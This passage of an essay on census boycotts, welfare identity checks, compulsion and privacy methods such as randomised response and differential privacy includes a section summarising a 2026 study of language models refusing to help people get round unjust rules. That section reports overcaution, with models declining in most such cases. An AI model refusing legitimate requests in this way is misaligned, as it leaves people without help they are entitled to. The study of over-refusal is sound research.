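An overseer can count several signs of evasion, including abandoned forms, optional questions left blank, requests to opt out, and drops in claims while need stays the same. Some of these signs have already proved useful. In the 2019 American census trial, abandoned forms showed a reaction to the citizenship question that did not appear in the overall response rate, and the Massachusetts researchers detected a fall in emergency visits without asking any patient about immigration status.

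A council using the housing agent could record the question at which each claimant stops. Suppose 4% give up at the question about who lives with them, and this rises to 9% after the council announces that it will share answers with the police. To test whether the sharing is the cause, the council could show a random half of claimants a promise not to share that answer and see whether fewer give up. This would measure the change in behaviour without identifying anyone who left, but the council would have to keep its promise.

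To use such figures, the council needs to have started counting before the change and to count small groups separately. Even then, falling claims could mean that rents have fallen, and a fall in refusals may only mean that people have started lying, as may have happened in West Germany in 1987. The council might also treat the rise as evidence of fraud and demand more documents, which would drive more people away.

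It still makes sense to treat evasion as a warning, provided that somebody outside the council sees the figures, because the council saves money when claimants give up. An overseer who sees people abandoning claims knows where to start asking questions, but she still needs a complaint or her own investigation to find out what went wrong.

### Identity checks on people who use AI

AI companies have started asking users for proof of identity or age. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might need to verify themselves with a government-issued ID to use some of its advanced models through its developer interface. It said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Without such a check, a company can ban an account but may not notice when the same person opens another.

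Age checks are meant to protect children. Pi and colleagues report that Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, restricted minors' chats and introduced age verification after lawsuits and media criticism, before the courts had resolved any of the individual cases. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users were under 18 from data such as when they were active and how long they had held an account. Adults it mistook for children could correct the error by sending a selfie to an outside verification company.

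When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and some other online content in July 2025, polls found that most people supported the rules but many doubted they would work. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the law behind them. Proton, which sells software that can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%. Some people used a video game character to fool face scans on the chat service Discord. That October, Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

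To find out whether its chatbot harms teenagers, a provider has to know which users are teenagers, so it faces the same problem as the housing auditor. Teenagers who pass as adults miss the protections for minors, and any harm they suffer is counted in the figures for adults. Stricter age checks would catch some of them, but others may switch to a model they can run on their own computers, where no company can see their age or what happens to them.

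## Is refusal legitimate, and does compulsion work?

If overseers cannot check how a system treats people who have left its records, a government may force people to stay in them. The fairness of doing so depends partly on why people refuse, and its usefulness depends on how good the compelled records are. The West German census boycotts are a good source of arguments about fairness, because campaigners, ministers and statisticians debated in public for years.

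### Fear of a later government

A record may outlast the government that promised to protect it. In 1983 an anonymous letter-writer reminded the premier of Hesse that the Nazis had not come to power carrying signs that announced their crimes. Gay campaigners, who knew the police had long kept "pink lists", asked people to imagine what the Gestapo could have done with computer files. Democracies have broken such promises too. During the Second World War, American officials used census data to help intern Japanese residents, as Frohman notes in his history of the boycotts in *Archiv für Sozialgeschichte*.

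This argument can hold even if persecution is unlikely. A woman can choose not to disclose her religion today, but once the government knows it, she can't take it back ten years later. If the possible harm is deportation or death, even a small risk may outweigh the public benefit of one more answer.

However, a persecutor may not need the census. Research that Frohman cites on the Nazi census of 1939 in Austria suggests that much of the data was out of date before officials had finished compiling it. The historian Szreter, in *The right of registration*, adds that the Nazis also used Europe's railways to deport Jews, and nobody concludes that railways are too dangerous to build. This comparison is only partly convincing, because railways don't help police identify Jews, as a list does.

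Fear of persecution is a strong reason to refuse to state one's religion, ethnicity, sexuality or immigration status, but a weak reason to refuse to say how one heats one's home. The Green politician Jutta Ditfurth ignored this difference when she called the 1987 census a "precursor to mass annihilation".

### Self-determination and opacity

Germany's constitutional court gave refusers a second argument when it recognized a right to informational self-determination. The jurist Adalbert Podlech had told the judges that privacy is a quality that people's dealings with each other can have, so people don't lose it simply by dealing with others. A woman may tell her doctor about an illness and her employer about her qualifications, and she still has privacy as long as she can keep the two conversations apart.

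But this right is narrower than its name suggests, since the court still let the state compel answers to the census. On this view, someone has good grounds to refuse if officials plan to pass their answers to the police, but not if they merely dislike being asked.

In *Poetics of Relation* (1990), the Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant argued more broadly that people who say they want to understand a stranger often measure her against a scale they already have and accept her only as far as she fits it. He demanded a "right to opacity" for everyone, meaning that people should not have to make themselves transparent to others to be accepted. He thought people could work together, and even feel solidarity, without fully grasping one another, and he did not want them to live in isolation.

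Glissant was writing about culture and colonialism, not benefit forms. A housing office doesn't need to understand a tenant in his sense, but it does need to know her rent. His argument might favour a form with six questions over an AI system that infers her habits from her bank statements, since the form leaves the rest of her life private. Opacity can also be dangerous for the weak. Anoup, the tenant in the late Roman Empire, was opaque to the emperor and completely exposed to his landlord.

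### When the form asks the wrong question

The West German Greens objected that official categories determine the answers in advance. Their example was the census question about travel to work. A woman who drives because there is no bus can report only that she drives, not how she would like to travel. Planners can then cite her answer as evidence that the area needs a bigger road.

Ulrike Erb, one of the party's computing experts, concluded from this that the census collected too little information. She thought it should also cover, for example, whether people's income was enough to live on and where they wanted better public transport.

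The Greens were right about the question, but refusing to answer it would not have helped. If contented drivers fill in the census and people who want buses boycott it, the planners' case for the road gets stronger. Somebody would also have to choose the categories in Erb's version, and Frohman doubts it could have worked for communities much larger or more complex than the alternative scene it came from.

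The objection is a better argument for giving people a say in what officials ask. The Greens wanted this too, along with the right to inspect planning documents and challenge decisions in court. The same point applies to the housing agent. If it can record a closed claim only as "awarded", "refused" or "withdrawn", it cannot record that a tenant gave up because a question frightened her, even if she would have explained this honestly.

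### Majority rule and the "informational tax"

In March 1987 Herbert Schnoor, the Social Democratic interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, wrote to Antje Vollmer, a Green member of the federal parliament. He said he could sympathise with individuals who did not support the census, but not with a party that called on people to obstruct a law parliament had passed. He added that he could not imagine that the Greens, as a democratic party, wanted to question majority rule.

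The Greens' own parliamentary lawyers agreed that the party had to respect majority rule, but they argued that the boycott was a struggle for the constitution because the state had not yet fully honoured the constitutional right to informational self-determination. This would have been a good argument in 1983, when all the established parties had voted for a law that turned out to be partly unconstitutional. It was weaker in 1987, after parliament had rewritten the law to meet the court's objections, but it still had some force because local census offices widely ignored the privacy precautions the court had required.

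Schnoor's argument also counts more heavily against secret falsification than against open refusal. The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as breaking the law publicly and non-violently, by people who accept the legal consequences and hope to change the majority's mind. Someone who returns a blank form with her name on it fits that description better than someone who secretly invents her answers, which gives the majority nothing to reconsider. Majority rule is also a poor answer to people who have no vote, such as most immigrants.

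The second objection to refusal is that a welfare state needs accurate figures. The newspaper *Die Zeit* argued that the state has to manage social problems as well as it can, and that reliable data at least makes good results more likely. The sociologist Wolfgang Zapf went further and called census answers an "informational tax" that all citizens owed as an act of solidarity. He worried about a growing gap between what people expected from state services and their willingness to give the state the information it needed to provide them.

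Zapf's comparison with taxes is a good one, partly because the temptation to refuse is the same. One missing answer in a country of 60 million makes no difference, just as one unpaid tax bill doesn't close a school, so each person can refuse and still benefit from everybody else's honesty. But the comparison also implies limits, because a government has to justify a tax and shouldn't collect more than it needs. Zapf and nearly all the other experts at the 1985 hearing said the state could not do without the full count, yet Germany later did. The state's need for good statistics does not by itself show that it needs an answer from everyone.

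Refusal can also hurt neighbours who comply. City officials noted in 1988 that they stood to lose 3,000 marks in federal funds for each person the census missed. At that rate, a boycott by 1,000 people would have cost their city three million marks.

This objection is serious against someone who refuses on principle and has little to fear, but weaker against an immigrant without legal status. If she answers, everyone in her city shares the money, but she alone bears the risk that an official will pass on her address. Her neighbours can reasonably ask her to accept some inconvenience for their sake, but not to risk deportation. The government could also remove much of the conflict by filling the gaps in its data from other sources, as West Germany did.

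### Registration as protection

Szreter makes the strongest case against refusal, which is that poor people need records more than anyone. His main example is England, where in 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's minister, ordered every parish to register baptisms, marriages and burials, partly to settle disputes about age, descent and inheritance. The system worked even though no more than a fifth of men and a tenth of women could read at the time.

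Laws of 1598 and 1601 made each parish support its own poor out of a local property tax. Parishes argued about who belonged to which, and from 1662 a series of Settlement Acts set rules for deciding. If a labourer fell ill in a town where he had worked for a year, and both the town and his birthplace refused to support him, a magistrate could hear the dispute. Sometimes an entry in a parish register settled it.

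Szreter argues that the registers and the Poor Law gave ordinary people security that did not depend on owning land or staying near their families, so they could move to find work. The English and Welsh stopped dying of famine by the later seventeenth century, well before the rest of Europe. Ireland and Scotland had neither the registers nor the Poor Law, and famine deaths did not end as early there.

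It is hard to know how much of this was due to the registers. England also had the relief itself, a tax to fund it, and magistrates whom people could easily reach. Szreter says only that the registers were "probably" crucial. The same settlement rules let parishes send poor newcomers back where they came from, so a register entry could be used against a person as well as for her.

Still, the basic point is sound, and a recent Italian case supports it. In October 2018 the interior minister, Matteo Salvini, issued a decree that stopped municipalities from registering asylum seekers. As *A contested script* explains, Italians need municipal registration to get social and health assistance, public housing or an identity card. Asylum seekers were not trying to stay out of the register. The government kept them out, and they lost access to many rights as a result. (Italy's constitutional court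 struck down the ban in 2020.)

Szreter accepts that the Dutch and South African registers served terrible purposes. He proposes treating each entry as the private property of the person it describes, who could use it to prove their identity. Officials and companies could not search it, except for public health research. He also suggests making the registers independent of national governments and answerable to the United Nations. A register like that would meet most of the boycotters' objections, but few governments would want to pay for one they could not search.

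Szreter's argument also doesn't necessarily extend to fingerprint databases. In *Documentary government and mathematical identification*, Breckenridge (2021) argues that biometric systems are an alternative to written registration rather than a continuation of it. A birth certificate records facts, such as parentage, that give a person claims on others, whereas a fingerprint match shows only that the same person has been recorded before.

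### Refusing a count and refusing an identity check

The strength of these arguments depends on what the person is refusing. A census needs answers from nearly everyone but has little lasting use for their names. Someone who refuses it still gets her pension and sends her children to school, and the harm falls on the public. This gives the state a fair reason to impose a modest fine, provided it keeps the answers away from the police and the tax office and has a good reason for asking anything sensitive.

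An identity check needs a name but concerns only the person claiming the benefit, so if she refuses, she mostly harms herself. The state has an interest in not paying the same benefit twice, so it can reasonably ask for some proof. But the penalty for refusing is usually losing the benefit, which may pay for her food or rent, and that is far harsher than a fine. A government that imposes this penalty should be able to show that the check prevents enough fraud to justify the harm and that no gentler check would work.

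### Canada's voluntary survey

Canada has tried both mandatory and voluntary forms of its long census questionnaire. Until 2006 it sent a mandatory form to one household in five, and people who refused to fill it in risked a fine or jail. In 2010 the Conservative government said it was wrong to threaten people over such personal questions, and replaced the form with a voluntary National Household Survey. Munir Sheikh, the head of the statistics office, resigned and said publicly that a voluntary survey could not replace a mandatory one. A new government brought back the mandatory form for 2016.

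| Year | Obligation | Share of households sampled | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Mandatory | 20% | 93.5% |
| 2011 | Voluntary | About 30% | 68.6% |
| 2016 | Mandatory | 25% | 97.8% |

The office sent out more forms in 2011 than in 2006, so it heard from a slightly larger share of households. But sending more forms does not correct nonresponse bias. The office withheld results for about a quarter of municipalities, mostly small ones, because too few people there had answered.

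Response to the Canadian census form fell by 25 percentage points when it became voluntary and rose by 29 when it became mandatory again. Compulsion probably explains most of both changes, although this was not a controlled experiment. Many Canadians were unusually enthusiastic about the 2016 census after the long political fight, which may be why its response rate was higher than in 2006.

The United States tested a voluntary survey before deciding whether to adopt one. In 2010 a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, that the American researchers had concluded it would lose about 30% of responses and heavily under-represent ethnic minorities, the poor and the very rich. The witness said that raising the response rate much above 70% would have been prohibitively expensive. This account is second-hand, but it fits what happened in Canada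 in 2011.

According to the witness, statisticians would also have no way to benchmark the results. They usually correct a voluntary survey by comparing it with a fuller source. If the census shows that 15% of adults are young men but only 10% of survey respondents are, they can give each young man's answers more weight. If the fuller source becomes voluntary too, they lose the figure they need for this correction. A good population register can supply some of these figures, but Canada and the United States don't have one.

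The researchers also found no difference in the number of questions left blank between people who answered voluntarily and people who were legally required to answer, even though reluctant people could opt out when answering was voluntary. This is mildly good news for compulsion, because it suggests that a legal duty does not lead to more incomplete forms. But it does not show whether the answers were true.

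### How compulsion can make an estimate worse

Suppose a city wants to know how many of its 1,000 households have a lodger they haven't told the landlord about, and 200 of them do. In a voluntary survey, 650 of the other 800 households answer, but only 50 of the 200 with a secret lodger do. Everyone who answers tells the truth. The response rate is 70%, and the survey finds a secret lodger in 50 of 700 households, or 7.1%, when the true figure is 20%.

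Now the city makes the survey compulsory. All 1,000 households answer, but the 150 reluctant ones with a lodger say they don't have one, so only 50 households, or 5%, report a lodger. Compulsion has made the estimate worse. It has also hidden the problem, because from the voluntary survey the city at least knew that 300 households were missing and could have sent someone to find out why.

The compulsory survey would be better on a question nobody minds answering, such as the number of rooms. Compulsion therefore improves data most where people have least to hide. An AI system trained on the compelled answers would learn the number of rooms accurately but not the number of lodgers, and its developers could not tell from the data which answers were unreliable.

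This example is too pessimistic because it assumes that every reluctant household lies. Some people answer truthfully because the law requires it, or because lying takes effort. As in West Germany in 1987, we cannot tell from the response rate how many people answer truthfully.

Compulsion can also make people trust their government less. Egon Hölder, who ran West Germany's statistical office, told the 1985 hearing that the boycott was threatening the quality of the data and that this made mandatory answers even more necessary. Frohman thinks this confused cause and effect, since the legal duty to answer was part of what people were resisting. He judges that the state eventually got its census but lost the loyalty of many citizens.

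Canada's experience suggests that this need not happen. Response to the restored mandatory form was higher than before, and the authorities had mostly enforced the census leniently. In 2013, in one of the few cases to reach court, a judge acquitted Audrey Tobias, an 89-year-old peace activist who had refused the short 2011 form because an American arms manufacturer helped process the census. West Germany, by contrast, had enforced its census harshly. People may accept a legal duty to answer if they trust the purpose and the penalties stay mild, although two countries are not enough to prove it.

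### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India has tested compulsory identity checks, with much more at stake than a fine. Its public distribution system sells heavily subsidised grain through local dealers to about 800 million people. Some of the grain never reaches these people, a loss that economists call leakage. To reduce it, the state of Jharkhand began requiring cardholders to confirm their identity at the shop, usually with a fingerprint scan checked against their record in Aadhaar, the national identity system.

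Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied this reform with the state's cooperation in 132 sub-districts, home to about 15 million beneficiaries. The government introduced the checks first in 87 sub-districts, chosen at random, while the other 45 continued as before. In early 2017, the researchers surveyed households about how much grain they had received and compared this with how much the government had sent to the dealers.

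The checks did not reduce leakage. They made rations harder to collect, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received less food. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economist Drèze and colleagues, calls this "pain without gain". His colleagues had reached similar conclusions from their own survey of 890 households.

In the areas without fingerprint checks, about 20% of the grain was leaking, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Dealers mostly stole by giving real customers less than they were owed, which a fingerprint check can't detect because it only verifies the customer's identity.

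In July 2017 the state began using the new digital records to decide how much grain each dealer should get. If the records showed that a dealer had not handed out all of last month's grain, the state subtracted the remainder from his next delivery. In the areas that had adopted the checks first, the average dealer had about 7.7 tonnes left over on paper, roughly a month's supply. But many dealers had already sold some or all of it, so they had little to give their customers when the new delivery didn't come.

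Deliveries in those areas fell by about 38% over the next four months, and roughly half of that reduction came out of people's rations. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people received nothing. Dealers and customers complained, and the state suspended the policy within four months, although it tried again in August 2018. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

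They also conclude that corruption fell, which Drèze disputes. The randomised comparison found no fall. Leakage fell after July 2017, but the state had introduced the second reform everywhere at once, so the researchers could only compare leakage before and after. The effect largely disappeared within three months. Drèze and colleagues think the state had mostly recovered grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and had made the dealers' customers pay for about half of it.

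Muralidharan and colleagues reply that much of the harm came from counting old stocks against the dealers. Where the checks had started later, dealers had smaller surpluses on paper and the disruption was milder. They infer that if the state had started every dealer from zero, it might have reduced leakage without taking food from anyone. That is plausible but untested. The evidence that people lost food is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting fall in corruption.

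The state had also cancelled ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar, calling them fake. Its own figures for the number cancelled ranged from about 300,000 to 1.16 million. The researchers' survey data suggest that most of these cards belonged to real households, and that people without a link tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste. The family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, had lost its card in this way.

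Hardly any of these people were refusing anything. An elderly widow whose fingerprints have worn away from manual work cannot pass a fingerprint check, even if she wants to comply. A rule meant to stop fraud or overcome refusal may therefore mainly affect people who cannot obey it. The official records would not show this, because a cancelled card looks the same whether it belonged to a fraudster or a hungry family, and the state listed the cancellations among its achievements.

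### Asking an AI how to get round a rule

People who want to avoid a rule have often asked friends or strangers on internet forums how to do it, and many now ask an AI system. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how language models respond when the rule is bad.

The researchers used a model to write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, there was a good reason to break it: the authority had no right to make it, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and digital platforms. A separate automated check rejected any case in which a reasonable person could have defended the supposedly bad rule.

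They put these requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They then used another model to check whether each answer gave advice the person could act on, and its results closely matched the judgements of two human reviewers.

The models declined to help in 75.4% of 19,430 responses when there was good reason to break the rule. They helped in the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% when the rule was fair, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. The models still declined 59.6% of the time when the researchers left out requests that called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as knowledge about hacking.

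The models often seemed to see the problem with a bad rule even when they declined to help people evade it. In more than half of these refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. A model could also be more willing to help without having better judgement. Grok 4 helped people evade bad rules most often, in 58.0% of cases, but it also helped them evade fair ones in 33.5%. The GPT-5.4 models helped people evade bad rules in no more than 10.8% of cases.

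The 75.4% figure probably understates how helpful the models were. Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as declining if it offered sympathy, general information or a legal route but did not help with the request itself. If a tenant asks how to hide a child from a landlord who illegally bans families, a model that explains how to report him may have given better advice. The models also date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced many of them.

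Real requests are harder to judge than those in the study, where the researchers had made the rule bad by design. In practice, a model has only the user's account, and a man hiding income from his children's mother can describe the child maintenance rules as unjust just as fluently as a journalist can describe censorship. Some caution is therefore reasonable, but a model that treats every rule as binding will also fail the journalist. In one of the test cases, a journalist working under an authoritarian government asked for help, and one model helped while another refused.

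What the model suggests instead of evasion matters for oversight. If it directs people who would have quietly evaded a rule to an appeal or a regulator, the institution may hear about problems it would otherwise have missed. This works for a tenant who can safely complain, but a tenant whose complaint would expose a relative to deportation may be left with no useful advice.

Pattison and colleagues also worry about the loss of public knowledge. A question on a forum stays there for the next person with the same problem, while a conversation with a model is usually private. If people stop asking in public and the models decline to answer, advice about bad rules could become scarce. Regulators and journalists would also lose evidence that a rule or form is faulty, such as a forum full of people asking how to get round the same benefit form.

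However, the company that runs the model can see the conversation. A person who asks a chatbot how to stay out of a register may create a record that she wants to, and if the company has checked her identity, that record will include her name.

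## How can designers learn what they need without identifying people?

When people are forced to answer questions, their answers are least reliable on the ones they most want to avoid, so designers may learn more if people have less to fear from answering. The easiest way to reduce that fear is to ask for less information. European data protection law already requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

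### Asking for less

A council that wants to know what share of its 100,000 tenants have damp homes can ask a random 1,000 of them. If they all reply, the answer will be accurate to about three percentage points, and the council doesn't have to ask the other 99,000 anything. But officials learn little about any one street from the sample, and it suffers from nonresponse bias just as a full count does.

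Dropping a question, particularly one that asks for an identifier, can also keep people in the data. In a large Census Bureau experiment that Don Dillman and colleagues described in 1993, a request for Social Security numbers reduced the response rate to a mailed form by about three percentage points. A council that cannot drop a question can often make it less precise. To apply a savings limit, the housing agent needs a record of whether a tenant's savings exceed it, not of how much she has in each account.

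The council can also delete names as soon as it has removed duplicates and checked for errors, so that no later government can obtain the list. But the council then cannot find a tenant again to learn whether she kept her flat, and an auditor cannot trace an eviction back to a decision. Early deletion therefore suits a survey much better than a benefit claim.

### Randomised response

Asking for less information doesn't help when the council needs to know what people are hiding. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to estimate how many people have done something without finding out which of them did it.

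Suppose the council wants to know how many tenants have left someone off their claim form. Each tenant in a sample spins a pointer where the interviewer cannot see it. The pointer lands on "I left someone off the form" with probability p, and otherwise on "I did not leave anyone off the form". The tenant says yes if the statement is true of her and no if it isn't, and never reveals which statement it was.

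If π is the true share of tenants who left someone off, the share who say yes will be:

pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The council knows p, because it made the spinner, and it can count the yeses. Rearranging the formula gives:

estimate of π = (observed yes share + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.75 and 35% of tenants saying yes, the estimated share who left someone off is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. Out of every 100 tenants, 15 said yes because they had left someone off and got the first statement, and 20 said yes because they had left nobody off and got the second. A yes is therefore weak evidence against any one tenant, since most who say it left nobody off.

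This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If n people answer a direct question truthfully, the variance of the estimate is π(1 − π)/n, which here is 0.16/n. With the spinner it is:

yes share × (1 − yes share) / (n × (2p − 1)²) = 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.25n = 0.91/n

That is about 5.7 times as large, so the council would have to interview 5,700 tenants to match the precision of 1,000 truthful direct answers. But if half the tenants who left someone off deny it when asked directly, a direct survey will give a figure of about 10% however many people take part.

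The loss of precision is less of a problem for companies with millions of users. In 2014 Google described a system called RAPPOR, which used a form of randomised response to collect statistics from Chrome browsers without learning any one user's settings for certain.

### Do people answer more truthfully?

To test whether randomised response makes people more honest, researchers need to know the truth already, and they rarely do. In a Dutch study published in 2000, Peter van der Heijden and colleagues interviewed people whom the authorities had caught committing benefit fraud, without telling them that the researchers knew. Between a fifth and a quarter admitted the fraud when asked directly, by an interviewer or a computer. Two versions of randomised response roughly doubled that share, to between 40% and 50%, but at least half of the people still hid the truth.

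Other validation studies are mildly encouraging. Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined six of them in 2005 and found that 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. Bryn Rosenfeld and colleagues compared survey estimates with the official result of Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure. Direct questions badly underestimated the vote against the measure, and randomised response came much closer.

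However, Leslie John and colleagues showed in nine experiments published in 2018 that the method can backfire. A tenant who has done nothing wrong may land on "I did not leave anyone off the form". The correct answer is yes, but it sounds like a confession, so she says no. If enough people do this, the estimate falls below what a direct question would have given. With p = 0.75 it turns negative once fewer than 25% say yes, and some of the experiments produced negative estimates. Researchers can tell that a negative estimate is wrong, but they may not notice when a positive one is too low.

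The method therefore depends heavily on whether people understand and trust the spinner. A spinner that an AI interviewer ran on a screen would be less convincing than one in the tenant's hand, because the software could record which statement came up. She could instead choose the statement using a fact only she knows, such as whether her mother's birthday falls in the first three months of the year.

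### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a general measure of this kind of protection. A procedure M, which includes some random noise, satisfies it if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure would have been almost as likely to publish any given result if that person's record had been different. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the likelihood can change, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

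Warner's spinner meets this definition. A tenant who left someone off says yes 75% of the time, and a tenant who didn't says yes 25% of the time, so the ratio is 3. The ratio for a no is also 3, which makes ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An official who thought there was a 20% chance that a particular tenant had left someone off would raise that to 43% after hearing her say yes. If he could make her answer again with a fresh spin, the ratio could reach 9, because each answer adds about 1.1 to ε. Organisations that use differential privacy therefore treat ε as a budget to divide among everything they publish.

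A statistics office can also collect true answers and add noise only to the totals it publishes, which is far more accurate than the spinner. If 200 of 1,000 tenants have left someone off, noise with the same ε will typically change the published total by one or two people. If all 1,000 use the spinner, the estimate will typically be off by about 27. But each tenant has to give the office her true answer, so the noise protects her from people who read the tables but not from the office.

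### Noise in the 2020 census

Totals can expose people even when they include no names. One table might show that seven people on a street are disabled, and another that six of those seven are under 75. If only one resident of the street is 75 or older, her neighbours can work out that she is disabled.

To make this harder, the US Census Bureau swapped some records between similar, nearby households in 1990, 2000 and 2010. The bureau later found in internal tests that linking the 2010 census to commercial data could re-identify more than 52 million people, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). For 2020, the bureau switched to differential privacy. It kept each state's total population exact and added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts.

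Many users of the data objected. Some census blocks, the smallest areas in the tables, appeared to contain children but no adults. Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested a trial version in 2021 and found that the noise made it hard to draw districts of equal population and tended to lower the counts for racially mixed areas. Alabama sued to stop the new method. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper questioned whether the bureau needed it, arguing that chance could explain much of the apparent success of its re-identification tests.

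The bureau responded by loosening the protection. It settled on an ε of 17.14 for the data on individuals in the redistricting tables, using a slightly weaker form of the definition. Taken literally, that allows a ratio of almost 28 million, although the bureau divided this budget among many figures. The final data were accurate enough for states to use. Alabama's case ended without a ruling against the method, and mapmakers across the country drew districts from the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

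The method also had some advantages for data users. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* points out that it let the bureau publish more detailed tables and report more openly how much its privacy protections had affected the tables' quality.

### The 2026 ban

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans adding noise to anything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must instead "coarsen" their figures, for example by rounding them or grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so it rules out the methods used in the 2020 census and the three before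 it.

The bureau defends the ban by saying that noise raised concerns about whether its statistics were accurate and trustworthy. The concern has some merit. If noise is added to a village's count of disabled residents, a published figure of 14 may be wrong and most readers won't know, whereas a range of "10 to 20" is vague but true. Rounding can also be enough for some purposes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been about to adopt noise for some of its data on companies, but now says that rounding and grouping let it publish more data while keeping company information confidential.

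But coarsening also distorts figures. Suppose a district's five villages each have four disabled tenants. Rounded to the nearest ten, each village's figure is 0, so the district total also comes to 0. If the office instead added noise with an ε of 1.1 to each figure, the district total would typically be within about three of the true 20. Rounding also gives no firm guarantee of privacy. If a fifth disabled tenant moves into one village, its published figure rises from 0 to 10, and a neighbour who knows about the other four learns that the newcomer is disabled.

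Small places could lose the most detail. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that schools there may get ages in five- or ten-year groups instead of single years. It also says the ban is likely to limit what the bureau can publish about its own mistakes, such as how many young children it missed in each county. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The last redistricting data published without noise, from 1980, had much less detail on race and location.

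Critics also complained that the order bypassed the public and expert review that usually precedes such a large change, according to the Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026). The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* accepts that a government may legitimately choose how to balance accuracy against confidentiality, but warns that a policy can demand more than any method can deliver.

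So far the damage has been smaller than critics feared. The main yearly tables from the American Community Survey, which usually appear in early September, came out on 29 October. The Census Bureau (2026) had said in August that it was looking for a way to release them while complying with the order. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the tables that contain small figures with those from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost data.

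However, these tables mostly cover places with at least 65,000 residents, which are the easiest to protect. The survey's five-year tables, which the Census Bureau (2026) plans to release in January 2027, will be a better test because they cover small towns and neighbourhoods. The bureau expects to finish moving the survey to the new rules by 2029. Its leaders have said that they are not discontinuing any data products, according to the Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26*, but they could keep a product and still publish far fewer tables in it.

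The ban looks too broad. The complaints about the 2020 data were strongest for very small areas, and the government could have addressed them by reducing the noise there or grouping only the smallest blocks. Instead, the agencies have lost every method for publishing detailed tables while protecting the people in them. The Association of Public Data Users says officials have cited the order as a reason to drop some demographic questions from the 2030 census, which would leave auditors with less data to compare an AI system's decisions against.

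### Proving one fact

Statistics are little use to the housing agent when it has to decide one woman's claim. It needs facts about her, but not every fact on the documents she sends. To show that she has reached pension age, she may have to send a passport scan that also shows her full date of birth, birthplace and passport number.

A digital credential can let its holder prove one fact without revealing the rest. The passport office scrambles each fact about the holder separately, using a different random number for each, and digitally signs the list of scrambled values. The holder's phone stores the list. When a council asks whether the holder has reached pension age, the phone sends the signed list, that one fact and its random number. The council scrambles the fact in the same way and checks that the result is on the list, where the other facts remain scrambled.

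The phone also doesn't have to contact the passport office each time. As the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) explains in *TechDispatch #3/2025*, this reduces the risk that the issuer will build a profile of where she uses the credential.

But the signature itself can identify her. It is a long number that stays the same each time, so a pharmacy, a bar and a housing office could compare records and work out that the same person had visited all three. The passport office could instead issue many single-use copies, each with a different signature. According to HPI, a German computer science institute, this is rather costly and doesn't help if the passport office joins in the comparison, because it knows which signatures it gave her.

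A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, suppose a colour-blind man thinks a red ball and a green ball are identical. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. His friend tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right only half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

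Credentials use more complicated mathematics to achieve a similar result. The woman's phone proves that it holds a valid passport office signature on a date of birth before a certain day, without showing the signature or the date. Each proof looks different, so the council cannot link it to her other visits, even with the passport office's help. The phone can also generate a number that is always the same for the housing office but different everywhere else, so the housing office can detect a second claim by the same person without learning who she is.

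The housing agent would still need her address and a bank account to pay her rent, so it could not treat her as anonymous. Credentials would mainly stop it from collecting information it doesn't need. They also cover only what an institution has already recorded, which leaves out a tenant who pays cash and has no written agreement.

### The European wallet

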